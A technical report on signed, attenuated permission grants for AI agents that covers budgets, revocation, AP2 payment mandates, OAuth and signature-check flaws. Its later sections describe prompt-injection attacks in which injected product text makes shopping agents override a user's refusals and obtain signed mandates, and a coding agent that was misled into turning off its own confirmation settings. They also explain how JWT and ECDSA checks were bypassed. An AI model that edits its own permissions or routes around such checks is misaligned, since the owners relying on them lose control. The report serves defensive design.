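Speed is no longer a strong reason to choose macaroons. Tenuo reports that fully checking a warrant takes about 55 microseconds on a laptop. In the company's own tests, narrow warrants reduced the success rate of attacks on groups of agents from 90% to zero. Niyikiza acknowledges that there is no public benchmark for comparing such systems.

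Niyikiza found the wording of limits harder than the cryptography. A rule that a file's path must begin with "/data/" also matches "/data/../etc/passwd", which the operating system treats as a file outside that folder. A child grant can therefore have narrower written limits than its parent and still let an agent reach a file that neither was meant to cover. The verifier has to convert each path to its final form before comparing it with the rule.

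### Two helpers and one budget

Both sub-grants in the invoice example obey the attenuation rules, since each has a total limit of 2,000 euros, which does not exceed the owner's. Agent A can make four payments of 500 euros, and Agent B can make six of 300 and one of 200. Together they can pay out 4,000 euros, and ten agents with such sub-grants could pay out 20,000.

This is consistent with the proof, because the owner's grant would permit each of these payments on its own. The total limit applies to all the payments together, and comparing one child with its parent doesn't take the other children into account. The chain that agent A presents to the bank doesn't show that agent B exists.

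The verifier can fix this by keeping one shared total for the owner's grant and adding every payment made under any of its sub-grants, so that signing another sub-grant does not create a new allowance. Hassan specifies a similar shared count, but of operations that change something rather than of euros. The verifier must work out for itself which original grant a request belongs to, because an agent that could supply its own label could use a new one to start a new count.

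Hassan identifies the original grant by a hash of its signature. This is risky with ECDSA, because an agent could make a second valid signature for the owner's grant and receive a new allowance. Using the grant's own identifier is safer.

In *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) treats passing on a budget as spending it. Before a sub-grant of 1,200 euros to agent A takes effect, the verifier deducts that amount from the invoice agent's 2,000. Agent B can then receive at most 800, and once the budget is used up, any further sub-grant fails. The sub-grants together can therefore never exceed the original budget.

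The disadvantage is that unspent money can become unusable. If agent A has spent only 300 euros when its sub-grant expires on Wednesday, agent B cannot use the other 900, because the transfer is final in Schrock's draft. A shared total avoids this, but it lets a busy or manipulated helper use up the whole budget before the other has paid anything.

The invoice company could combine the two by giving each helper a limit of 1,200 euros and keeping the shared total of 2,000. If agent A spends 1,100, agent B can still spend 900. A payment goes through only if it is within both limits.

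All these methods need to keep their records in one place, as Hassan and Schrock both acknowledge. An offline verifier can therefore confirm that a payment is within the limit per invoice, but cannot check what other helpers have spent elsewhere. The company can either route all payments through the proxy that holds its bank password or give each verifier a fixed share of the budget in advance.

### A grant made out to one holder

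Macaroons and Biscuit tokens are normally bearer tokens. The sub-grants for agents A and B instead use holder binding, so each helper's client must sign its requests with the private key that matches the public key in its sub-grant. In Tenuo's demonstration, an attacker copied a warrant and presented it from another agent, and the verifier refused it because the request was not signed with the matching key.

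Holder binding does not help if the rightful holder is misled. If a false invoice leads agent A's model to propose a payment, the agent's client signs the request as usual. Agent A could also sign requests on behalf of an agent that nobody approved, and the bank would see only agent A's valid signature. A thief who steals both the private key and the sub-grant can use them.

Some forms of holder binding are weaker than a signature. In the one method that Schrock's draft requires every system to support, the holder sends the verifier a 32-byte secret, and the verifier hashes it and compares the result with a value in the grant. Anyone who receives the secret can reuse it, as with a password.

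Including parent grants in a grant chain creates another gap. Neil (2026), writing on the IETF's OAuth mailing list, pointed out that adding a condition to a macaroon removes the earlier tag, but creating a child grant under Niyikiza's scheme removes nothing. Agent A receives the owner's grant as part of its chain, and Neil asked what would stop Agent A from sending this wider grant back to the agent it came from.

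The bank would be safe, because Niyikiza's rules require whoever uses a grant to prove possession of the key it names, and agent A doesn't have the invoice agent's key. But the invoice agent does have it, so if its client carried out any request that arrived with a valid grant, agent A could send it the owner's grant and have it pay a supplier that agent A isn't allowed to pay. This would be the confused deputy problem again, so the invoice agent's client should demand the same proof from agent A that the bank would.

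A narrow sub-grant also achieves little if the helper already has a wider one. ANP2 Network, in *Your agent doesn't have a trust problem. It has an authority problem*, describes an agent that still holds a broad grant from last week's job. The agent can present that grant for today's task, and every signature and limit check will pass. Holder binding doesn't prevent this because both grants name the same key. ANP2 Network recommends tying each grant to one task, so that the verifier refuses it for any other. The verifier then needs to get the task from a source the agent cannot influence, such as a purchase order number in the company's records.

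### Cancelling a parent

On Wednesday at 10:00 the owner learns that someone has taken over the invoice agent's computer, and revokes the agent's grant. The sub-grants should stop working too, since the intruder may have written them.

Nelson's draft lets the person revoking a receipt choose whether to revoke its descendants too. If they do, software finds and revokes every descendant. Otherwise, only the named receipt stops working and its children remain valid, which Nelson presents as a way to remove one agent without disturbing the rest. Leaving the children valid is useful when an agent has finished its work, but dangerous when someone has taken the agent over.

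Searching for sub-grants works only if somebody has a record of them. Niyikiza's tokens and Biscuit let a holder create sub-grants without telling anyone, so the owner may not know which ones exist. It is more reliable for the verifier to check every grant in the chain against the list of revoked grants. Agent B's chain contains the owner's grant, so revoking that grant stops agent B and every other helper.

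The revocation still has to reach the verifier. Nelson recommends that revocations reach all active verifiers within 60 seconds, and that a verifier become more cautious if one has not arrived 300 seconds after publication. But a verifier cannot detect that a revocation is missing if it has no reason to expect one. It needs regular signed updates, including ones that report no changes, and should fail closed when an update is late.

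Birgisson and colleagues describe a similar safeguard for macaroons, in which each request must include a short-lived proof from a service that tracks revocations. If the agent cannot get a new proof, its permission lapses. This protects the company when the connection fails, but the agent can no longer work offline.

A verifier that never connects cannot receive a revocation, so it keeps accepting the grant until expiry. If the owner revokes the grant on Wednesday at 10:00, the verifier would continue to accept agent B's requests until Friday at 18:00 in the company's time zone, 56 hours later. Hassan's design has no revocation and relies on early expiry.

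The invoice agent could reduce this delay by signing sub-grants that last an hour and renewing them. If someone took over agent B, the invoice agent would stop renewing B's sub-grant, and the intruder would lose access within the hour. But an intruder who controls the invoice agent can sign a new sub-grant every hour until the owner's grant expires, so the offline verifier's only protection in that case is an early expiry date on the owner's grant.

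## Signed grants in payments and company sign-in systems

All of the invoice company's permissions start with a signature from the owner's key. In the payment and sign-in systems that businesses already use or are now standardising, that signature often comes from someone else's key, such as a software vendor's or a sign-in server's. Whoever holds that key can give an agent permission without asking the owner, so the best way to compare these systems is by who holds the signing key.

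### Buying with the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. Its grants are called mandates. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) describes the three mandates in version 0.1. The Intent Mandate stated what the user wanted, the Cart Mandate listed the items and the price, and the Payment Mandate authorised the transfer. The user approved and signed each one.

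The current version of AP2, 0.2, dates from April 2026 and has two kinds of mandate. According to its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies that handle the money what the agent may pay. Each has an open form, which sets limits for a purchase that nobody has chosen yet, and a closed form, which authorises one particular purchase.

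Suppose the invoice company wants its agent to buy a printer, and the owner is available to approve the purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes these steps:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a description of it, including the price.
2. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both contain the hash of the merchant's signed description.
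3. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that no language model may operate, shows the drafts to the owner. The owner approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
4. A credential provider, such as the owner's digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the basket it signed. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same basket.
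6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, which serve as evidence in a dispute.

The shared hash prevents someone who steals the Payment Mandate for a 180-euro printer from using it to pay for a different basket. Ordinary code must do all the checking, even at companies that use models for other work.

### When the buyer is absent

The owner may prefer to let the agent wait for a discount. Before leaving, they approve an open Checkout Mandate that lists acceptable printers and merchants, and an open Payment Mandate with a budget. Both contain the agent's public key. When the price drops, the agent writes closed mandates for the purchase and signs them with its own key. The services accept a closed mandate if:

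- the open mandate has a valid signature from a key they trust
- the closed mandate has a valid signature from the agent's key named in the open one
- the closed mandate contains the hash of the open one
- the purchase is within every limit in the open mandate

This is also attenuation, but here the agent writes the narrower grant for its own use. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every model as a possible attacker. A misled agent may still choose a bad printer, but the limits cap the loss.

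Checking a basket against an open mandate takes some care when the owner has allowed alternatives. Suppose the owner asked for one printer, either model A or model B, and one toner cartridge. AP2 suggests treating this as a flow problem. Each entry on the owner's list can send up to its quantity to matching products in the basket, and each product can receive up to the quantity in the basket. The basket passes if:

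- maximum flow = number of items requested = number of items in the basket

With printer A and a cartridge, all three numbers are 2, so the basket passes. With both printers and a cartridge, the flow is still 2 but the basket holds 3 items, so the merchant must refuse it.

The table shows who signs each document. The older names match only roughly.

| Document | Nearest document in version 0.1 | Signer if the owner is present | Signer if the owner is absent |
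|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Intent Mandate | not needed | owner or agent provider |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Cart Mandate | owner or agent provider | agent |
| Open Payment Mandate | none | not needed | owner or agent provider |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Payment Mandate | owner or agent provider | agent |

AP2 lets the agent provider, the company that supplies the agent, run the trusted surface and sign with its own key if the merchant and the payment companies trust it. In the documentation's example of an open Checkout Mandate, the signing key is called "agent-provider-key-1". The provider is supposed to sign only what the owner has approved, but a dishonest or compromised provider could sign anything. An owner who wants a mandate to prove their own approval needs the other arrangement, in which the signature comes from their own credential.

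AP2 also protects less well than it should against repeated spending. A misled agent might sign several purchases under one open mandate. The security text says that the model (the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent) should not sign another purchase until it receives a receipt showing that the earlier one failed. The payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The owner should therefore choose a credential provider that keeps its own running total.

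### Who maintains the payment standards

Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, to keep the protocol independent of any one platform, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that the alliance announced two working groups on 28 April, one for authentication by agents and one for payments. They will define how agents authenticate users, confirm what users want and carry out transactions. Both groups are continuing work on AP2 and will have to reconsider its cryptography, because the published examples use ECDSA on the P-256 curve, which the NSA wants operators to replace.

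Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it developed with Google, according to Glenbrook's *Building the Trust Layer for Agentic Payments with AP2 and Verifiable Intent*. The name suggests a record others can use to check what the buyer wanted. Such a record is independent proof only if it is signed with the buyer's own key. If a card issuer or an agent's supplier signs for the buyer, the merchant has to trust that company's account of what the buyer approved.

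EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has published a draft framework for purchases by AI agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would give merchants, card issuers and networks access to information about what the consumer authorised, which they don't routinely exchange today.

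### What security tests of AP2 found

In published tests, researchers misled the model before anyone signed, or found faults in the code that handles mandates and payments, without having to forge a signature.

Debi and colleagues built a shopping agent on version 0.1 with the model Gemini-2.5-Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the request. This never happened without the hidden text. In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to get the agent to reveal someone else's stored details and succeeded twice. These are small tests of a single older model, but any mandate that followed these attacks would still have been valid.

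Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera went further in *Poisoned Mandates*, attacking AP2's reference implementation, the sample software that shows developers how to build the protocol. Text in one product description led the agent to override a user who had refused seven times and to get past eight steps meant for a human, including a one-time password. Every attack ended with a valid, signed Payment Mandate for a purchase the user had never approved. The most likely explanation is that the agent could reach the approval step, as with the emailed codes that protect some cryptocurrency wallets. AP2's own rule that no model may operate the trusted surface would prevent this if the software enforced it.

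Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 as a whole. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high in at least one of five ways of setting up the system. Each rating combines an ordinary severity score with a score for the risks that agents add, both out of 10:

- rating = (ordinary severity + agent score) ÷ 2 × 0.97

The factor of 0.97 accounts for the attacks having been demonstrated but not yet seen in real use. Misleading the agent before signing scored 8.3 and 6.5, for a rating of 7.2. The scores are judgements, so the order of the threats is more informative than the exact values.

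The rating of a threat also depends on the set-up. Reusing a mandate scored 6.3 with one shopping agent and 6.7 with several, because several agents can use the same mandate at once. If the shopping agent and the merchant's agent share a tool server, whoever controls that server can mislead both sides of the sale. The owner may also approve a purchase from a marketplace without knowing which seller will supply the goods. The company could reduce that risk by listing sellers as well as marketplaces in its mandates, provided the marketplace reveals who the sellers are.

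The faults in the code would remain even if the model were perfect. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reports 14 in the reference implementation of version 0.2, nearly all found by analysing the code rather than attacking a running system. Three affect only the Python version, and eight also appear in the Go version or in shared code. Louck attributes the other three to the specification, including a failure to enforce limits on payees. But the security text says that checking a mandate's limits covers payees, so a company should test this before relying on it.

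One of the faults lets two requests redeem the same payment token because the software checks the token and marks it as used in separate steps. In Louck's tests, a single program never spent the money twice, but two copies running side by side did so in 30% of trials when the gap between the steps was 0.1 milliseconds, and in 57% when it was 2 milliseconds. Deliberately synchronised requests caused a double payment every time. The fix is to check and mark the token in one uninterruptible step, as the invoice client does with its running total.

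### When a server signs instead

Company systems mostly use OAuth, in which an authorisation server issues tokens once the user consents. Some tokens are signed with the server's key. Others are random strings, and the service that receives one queries the server to find out what it permits. The user signs nothing in either case, so the service has to trust the server's record of what the user approved.

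The server can therefore issue a permission that the user never saw. An administrator may have approved an app for the whole company, a programming error may attach the wrong permissions, or a thief may have stolen the server's key. The model still can't sign its own token, because it doesn't hold the server's key either. But the server must apply its own rules and never widen a token's permissions just because the agent's client requests it.

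Several OAuth extensions make tokens more like the grants described earlier. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), an Internet-Draft, applies some of these extensions to agents without introducing a new protocol.

An ordinary OAuth permission is a short label such as "payments", which doesn't specify a payee or an amount. With Rich Authorization Requests, the client instead sends a structured description, for example of a payment of 430 euros to ACCT-1180. The server can show these details on the consent screen and put them in the token. The resulting token has almost the same content as a signed grant, but the server signs it.

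DPoP adds holder binding to OAuth. The server puts a hash of the client's public key in the token. With each request, the client sends a signed statement containing the web address and the time, and the service checks that the key used to sign it matches the hash in the token. This proves which program is using the token, but adds no evidence that the owner approved anything.

Token exchange, which lets an agent obtain a narrower token for a helper, can also record who is acting for whom. If the invoice agent's client exchanges an employee's token for one of its own, the new token can name the employee and identify the agent as acting for them. A service can then apply stricter limits to the agent than to the employee. The issuing server's policy determines what the new token permits, so the service can't verify for itself that the new token permits less than the original.

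The Model Context Protocol has an extension for companies that want to control which outside services their agents may use. It relies on the Identity Assertion grant. In OAuth, a "grant" is a way of obtaining a token, which differs from the meaning used so far. Suppose an employee's agent needs to read records at an accounting service:

1. The employee signs in to the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff accounts.
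2. The agent's client asks the identity provider for access to the accounting service.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy and signs a short-lived statement about the employee, addressed to the accounting service's authorisation server.
4. The client presents this statement to that authorisation server, which issues an access token.

By design, the employee sees no consent screen for the accounting service. The company decides which services its staff may connect, so an employee can't approve a risky one by clicking through a prompt. Without a consent screen, the resulting token contains no evidence that the employee wanted the connection.

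### Server signing or owner signing

| System | Key that signs the permission | Who could issue one without the owner's approval |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice company's grant | owner's | a thief with the owner's key |
| AP2 with the owner's credential | owner's | a thief with the owner's key |
| AP2 with a trusted agent provider | agent provider's | the agent provider |
| OAuth token | authorisation server's | whoever runs the server |
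| Identity Assertion grant | identity provider's, then the service's authorisation server's | whoever runs either system |

The best argument for server signing is that one administrator can change the rules for every agent at once. If the company decides that no agent may pay more than 300 euros, the server applies that limit to every token it issues from then on. Owner-signed grants with the old limit would stay valid until they expired or the owner revoked them. When an employee leaves, the administrator can stop all new tokens by closing one account. Tokens already issued may work until they expire, unless the service checks each request with the server.

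Servers are also easier to adopt because companies already have identity systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) names OAuth 2.1 and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID among the maturing tools for identifying and managing agents. A bank can't use a new format for owner-signed grants if its systems can't read it. Products for human approval are appearing too. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) mentions fingerprint authentication for agents from the company Token and signed authorisation from another company, Proof.

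Owners who sign their own grants don't have to trust a company to run an authorisation server for them. A thief who steals an authorisation server's key can write tokens for every user of that server, while a stolen owner's key gives access only to that owner's resources. The signed grant is also better evidence. If the invoice company denies having approved a payment, a bank with an owner-signed grant already has proof of the approval, but a bank with an OAuth token can prove only that the server issued it and has to ask the server's operator for a record of the consent.

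Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not whether someone validly granted the authority. For example, an employee who used the company's key may have had no right to commit its money.

The distinction is less sharp when a company runs its own authorisation server, because the server's key then belongs to the owner. But the server still signs automatically, many times a day, while a person reads a weekly grant and then signs it on a separate device. The server's key is easier to misuse because it is online and signs automatically.

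A company can use different methods for different tasks, or combine them. In AP2, the owner can sign the mandate, and the credential provider then issues a token for a single payment. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator also turns an owner's approval into a short-lived token. OAuth is probably enough for access to a company's own files, where the company already controls the server. For payments to outsiders, combining the owner's signature with a short-lived token seems better, because the signature fixes the limits and the token is easy to cancel.

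### Proving permission without showing the terms

A bank that checks the invoice grant also learns who the company's suppliers are and how much it is willing to pay them. AP2 reduces this problem with selective disclosure. A mandate contains a hash of each term, and the agent reveals only the terms that apply to the purchase. The merchant can check that a revealed term matches its hash without seeing the other terms.

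*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company could prove that a payment is within its limit without disclosing the limit.

The verifier receives a public statement x. It contains the agent's identifier, a hash of the request, a hash of the context (such as the level of risk), the policy's identifier, a one-time number and a timestamp. The agent's side keeps the private data w. This consists of a secret key, a random value r, private attributes such as a spending limit, and the full request and context. The statement and the private data fit together if:

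- Commit(secret key, r) = the agent's identifier
- Hash(request) = the request hash in x
- Hash(context) = the context hash in x
- Policy(attributes, request, context) = yes

The function Commit fixes the secret key without revealing it. The agent's side produces a proof that it knows some w meeting all four conditions. The verifier accepts if the proof passes, the one-time number is new and the timestamp is recent.

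The design aims for several security properties:

- *Soundness:* nobody can produce an accepted proof if no suitable private data exists.
- *Principal binding:* a proof made for one agent fails for another.
- *Request binding:* a proof for a payment of 430 euros fails for one of 9,800.
- *Policy binding:* a proof made under one version of the policy fails under another.
- *Context binding:* a proof made for one context fails in a different one.
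- *Replay resistance:* an accepted proof doesn't work a second time.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández argue informally that an attacker who broke the first four would also have to break the underlying proof system, a hash function or the commitment. They have yet to give full proofs. Replay resistance also depends on the verifier keeping correct records of used numbers.

The prototype implements only part of this. It uses Groth16, a proof system with short proofs, and expresses the conditions as 531 arithmetic constraints. It ties each proof to an agent and to a hash of the agent's plan, but not to the context or the policy's identifier. Groth16 needs a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret values from it could forge proofs. The system doesn't resist attacks by quantum computers, and nobody has independently audited the circuit.

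The design also doesn't specify whose key signs the permission. The four conditions tie the secret key to the agent but don't tie the private attributes to the owner. If the spending limit is one of those attributes, the agent's client could enter 10,000 instead of 500 and still produce a valid proof. The owner still has to authorise the terms that a zero-knowledge proof hides, so the policy could require the owner's signature on the attributes, or whoever sets up the system could build the limit of 500 into the policy itself.

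### How long the checks take

Checking a signature takes so little time that speed is rarely a reason to skip it. Louck built a proxy called PCAT that checks requests between agents and commercial services, and timed each of its parts over 3,000 calls on a laptop. The table compares these times with the zero-knowledge prototype's times and the earlier figure for Tenuo's warrants.

| Check | Time | What the figure includes |
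|---|---|---|
| Tenuo warrant, full check | about 0.055 ms | company's own test on a laptop |
| PCAT, permission to call a tool | 0.083 ms | median, without network time |
| PCAT, one ECDSA signature | 0.209 ms | median, without network time |
| Zero-knowledge proof, checking | 309 ms | average of 20 runs, with program start-up |
| Zero-knowledge proof, creating | 352 ms | average of 20 runs, with program start-up |

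The last two figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández started a new program for each measurement. Preparing the private data took another 62 milliseconds, so a complete proof and check took about 0.7 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a few invoices a day, but it would add almost 12 minutes to a task with a thousand tool calls. Their paper also cites a delegation system by Prakash that checks its tokens in less than a millisecond.

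In Louck's tests, attacks from four classes of fault succeeded every time without PCAT and never with it. For a fifth class, in which passwords appear in web addresses, PCAT could only give a warning. It let through all 10,000 harmless requests. These are good results for known faults, but PCAT doesn't interpret product descriptions, so it wouldn't stop a listing that misleads the model. It also checks only web traffic, and some of the faults in AP2's reference code involve files on the same machine.

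Mandato and Agent Authenticator have no measurements yet, and AP2's specification gives no figures for checking times or blocked payments. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment, so their results don't show how often AP2 stops fraud against real shoppers.

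## What follows when the signature check is bypassed

A model cannot raise its own permissions as long as the agent cannot use the owner's private key, the client checks every action, the agent cannot change anything the check relies on, the owner's software never signs based on the model's output alone, and the checking code is correct. Developers have already had to fix several failures of these conditions, some in AI agents and some in older signature-checking software.

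### Permissions the agent could edit

GitHub Copilot is a programming assistant that can work as an agent inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. In 2025 it asked users to confirm risky actions unless automatic approval was turned on in a settings file. The agent could edit that file, so malicious text in something the model read could lead it to switch off the confirmations and run commands on the developer's computer.

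GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the editor saved every edit before asking the user whether to keep or undo it. The GitHub researcher who tested this changed a different setting, which determined what program the editor started for a connected tool server. The editor reloaded its settings and started the new program before the researcher could respond.

The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) is the official record of the flaw, CVE-2025-53773. It lists Visual Studio 2022, another Microsoft programming tool, as affected from version 17.14.0 until it was fixed in 17.14.12. In VS Code, the developers stopped the agent from editing files outside the project folder. One of the reported attacks changed a settings file inside the folder, so they also required confirmation for edits to sensitive files.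 The current VS Code security guide warns that this confirmation does not cover every change made through commands or other tools, and that automatic approval can skip it.

Willison (2025) points out in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that locking an agent out of its own settings doesn't help if another agent on the same computer can change them.

OpenClaw had a similar fault in 2026. Its model had a tool for changing the configuration of the gateway, the central program that runs the agents. The tool worked only in the owner's sessions, and a list of forbidden settings was supposed to protect the important ones. OSV's *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that the list omitted the sandbox policy, the choice of plugins, the gateway's authentication and other settings. A misled model could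 change them. Version 2026.4.20 added the missing settings to the list.

The longer list lasted only until version 2026.4.23. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that the hand-maintained list had not kept up with the software. A misled model could still change how commands ran, where the program sent credentials, and some of the owner's policies, and those changes persisted after a restart. OpenClaw's developers replaced it with a short list of permitted settings, mostly for prompts and the choice of model, and the gateway now rejects every other change.

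The two kinds of list behave differently when the software grows:

- With a list of forbidden settings: changeable = all settings − forbidden settings
- With a list of permitted settings: changeable = permitted settings

The first rule lets the model change any new setting until somebody remembers to forbid it, while under the second the model can't change a setting that people forgot to consider.

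According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the model's gateway tool can no longer write to the configuration. The model has to request a change, and ordinary code turns the request into one of a fixed set of operations. Under the default permission level, Full Access, OpenClaw then makes any permitted change without asking anyone. An owner who wants to approve changes has to choose a stricter level.

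An owner's signature on each approved command would not have helped with Copilot, because the setting the model changed removed the need for approval. If the owner had signed the whole settings file, the client could have refused an altered file. But the client would have had to keep the pinned key, and the rule that settings need a signature, somewhere the agent could not edit.

The same condition applies to OpenClaw. A signature on the sandbox policy would have exposed an unauthorised change to it. But the model could also change authentication settings and policy controls, and a programmer might easily have stored the pinned key and the switch for signature checking with them. A misled model could then have replaced the key or turned the check off. OpenClaw's plugins run inside the gateway program. If the verifier ran there too, a malicious plugin could alter it without touching any signed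 file.

### Checks that accept a bad signature

A signature check can also fail when the key and the settings are safe, because the code leaves out a test.

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The verifier also has the document's hash *z*, the owner's public key *Q* and the fixed starting point *G* on the curve. It checks whether:

- *r* = first coordinate of (*z* ÷ *s*) × *G* + (*r* ÷ *s*) × *Q*

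The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large number *n*, and dividing by *s* means multiplying by its inverse. Zero has no inverse, but Java's code returned zero as the inverse. *Two zeros bypass Java's ECDSA signature check* (Böck, 2022) explains that if *r* and *s* were both zero, the verifier compared zero with zero. The check therefore passed for every document and every public key.

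Java did not check whether either number in the signature was zero. Schneier notes in *Java Cryptography Implementation Mistake Allows Digital-Signature Forgeries* that neither number can be zero in a genuine signature. The flaw, CVE-2022-21449, entered Java in version 15, when its developers replaced older C++ code. According to Connect2id, which maintains a library for signed tokens, Neil Madden discovered it in November 2021 and Oracle released a fix on 19 April 2022. Connect2id's own library blocked only signatures in which both numbers were zero, although the company had thought it blocked all the dangerous values. Other values could also bypass the check. Requiring both numbers to lie between 1 and *n* − 1 excludes them all.

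If the invoice company's client had relied on this code, a pinned key would not have protected it, because the key had no effect on the result. Anyone could have written a grant for 10,000 euros. Böck notes that Project Wycheproof, a public set of tests from Google, would have caught the flaw. The company can run such tests on its own verifier after every update. The tests need to include invalid signatures, because a verifier that accepts everything passes any test that uses only valid ones.

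Software for JSON Web Tokens, a common format for signed statements, has failed in a different way, by trusting the header that names each token's signature algorithm. The standard includes an algorithm called "none", for tokens that another system has already checked. Some libraries treated a token marked "none" as correctly signed, so anyone could write a token and use it to log in as someone else (Chosen Plaintext, 2015).

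Most libraries then began refusing unsigned tokens whenever the verifier had a key, but the sender could still choose among the other algorithms. Some use a public-key signature, and others use a MAC, which needs a shared secret. If a library expected a public-key signature but received a token marked as using a MAC, it would treat the public key as the shared secret. Anyone who knew the public key could therefore forge a token.

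In both cases the libraries never checked whether the token used the algorithm the verifier expected. Chosen Plaintext recommends that verifiers choose the algorithm themselves and keep a separate key for each algorithm. Threatpost reported that the maintainer of the Python library added a list of permitted algorithms.

A similar fault appeared in March 2026 in pac4j-jwt, a Java library. OSV's *pac4j-jwt JwtAuthenticator Authentication Bypass* (2026) rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The library accepted an unsigned token if it arrived inside an encrypted one. Anyone who has the server's public key can encrypt a message, so encryption doesn't show who wrote it. According to the security company Snyk, the library skipped the check when the signature was missing, instead of refusing the token. The pac4j project fixed the fault in versions 4.5.9, 5.7.9 and 6.3.3.

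Cisco's node-jose library, described earlier, checked signatures with whatever public key the token contained. NVD's *CVE-2018-0114 Detail* attributes this to the library following the token standard. The standard allows a token to carry a key, but that is no reason to trust the key.

| Flaw | What the software accepted | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Java, 2022 | a signature made of zeros | are *r* and *s* within the permitted range? |
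| Token libraries, 2015 | a token marked "none" | is this the expected algorithm? |
| Token libraries, 2015 | a MAC made with the public key | is this the expected algorithm? |
| node-jose, 2018 | a signature made with the sender's own key | is this a key the verifier already trusts? |
| pac4j-jwt, 2026 | an unsigned token inside an encrypted one | is there a signature at all? |

Code that compares an action with its limits can be wrong too. VS Code's tool for fetching web pages had a list of trusted sites, but it compared addresses with a text pattern instead of splitting them into their parts, so it trusted some addresses that only contained a trusted name. A misled model could then send a developer's access token to a stranger's website. The owner's signature on the list would not have prevented this, because the list was correct. The tool now asks for confirmation before it fetches any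 new address.

### Actions that never reach the check

Even a perfect verifier cannot stop an action that bypasses it. GitHub's researcher found that VS Code's built-in browser, meant for testing websites on the developer's machine, could also open outside websites without asking for confirmation. A misled model could therefore use it to send out the same access token. VS Code's developers fixed this by making the browser ask for confirmation too.

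Adding checks one tool at a time leaves other tools unchecked, and an agent may find one. VS Code's guide lists several partial protections. The editor's sandbox covers commands and other supported processes, but not every tool. Users can add hooks, small programs that inspect an agent's actions, but the guide warns against treating a hook as a universal permission check because it might not see every action, and the agent might carry on if the hook crashes. An organisation can set central rules for Copilot that the editor's other agents, Claude and Codex, cannot enforce. VS Code disables those agents when such rules apply, unless an administrator makes an exception.

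Scheduled jobs are another easily overlooked way around the check. OpenClaw has a tool that creates jobs which keep running after the original task ends. Suppose the invoice agent schedules a payment of 400 euros every Monday. If the client checks the grant only when the agent creates the job, the payments will continue after the grant expires on Friday. The client has to check the grant again each time the job runs. OpenClaw recommends denying the scheduling tool to agents that handle untrusted content.

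The company can look for unchecked routes by listing every way money can leave its account, including direct debits, card payments and the bank's website. It should then remove the agent's access to every route except the checked one. It can also compare the bank statement with the client's records each evening, since a payment that appears only on the statement did not go through the client.

### When the verifier is down

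A company that depends on its agent may want an emergency mode, in which the client allows actions when it cannot reach the verifier. With this mode in place, an attacker who can overload the verifier or cut its network connection no longer needs a grant. The mode is also easy to forget, because it has no effect while the client can reach the verifier.

Nelson's draft generally forbids bypassing the signature check. Whenever the verifier refuses an action, it must also offer a safe alternative that only records the refusal and the state of the session.

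For payments that cannot wait, a narrow grant signed in advance is safer than an emergency mode without limits, which would risk the whole account. If the grant allows 300 euros to the electricity company, and the client can check it with a local copy of the verifier, an outage puts only those 300 euros at risk.

The draft's offline mode is a limited form of emergency mode, because the client checks everything except revocation. Each decision must be labelled to show whether the client was offline and whether it checked for revocation. When the connection returns, the company can use these labels to find every payment made under a grant it had already cancelled.

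### Valid signatures the owner never intended

The remaining premises concern the private key. Suppose the owner gets tired of signing a new grant every Monday and moves the key to a signing service, a program that signs documents for other programs. If the service signs whatever it receives and the agent can reach it, a misled model can write its own grant for 10,000 euros and have it signed. Keeping the key in a tamper-proof chip doesn't prevent this, because the chip protects the key from copying but still signs what the service sends it.

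A safer service writes the grant's terms itself, using a policy that the agent cannot edit, rather than accepting finished documents. The agent can ask only for "next week's invoice grant", and anything beyond the policy needs the owner's approval on a separate device. The service should also record each signature and refuse to sign a second grant for the same week. Otherwise, the agent could collect twenty grants of 2,000 euros each.

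A thief who copies the key can sign any terms on their own computer, without using the company's systems. Nelson recommends keeping the key in hardware that makes copying infeasible on modern devices. Someone who briefly gets hold of the device and its PIN can still sign with it, and could prepare grants for months ahead.

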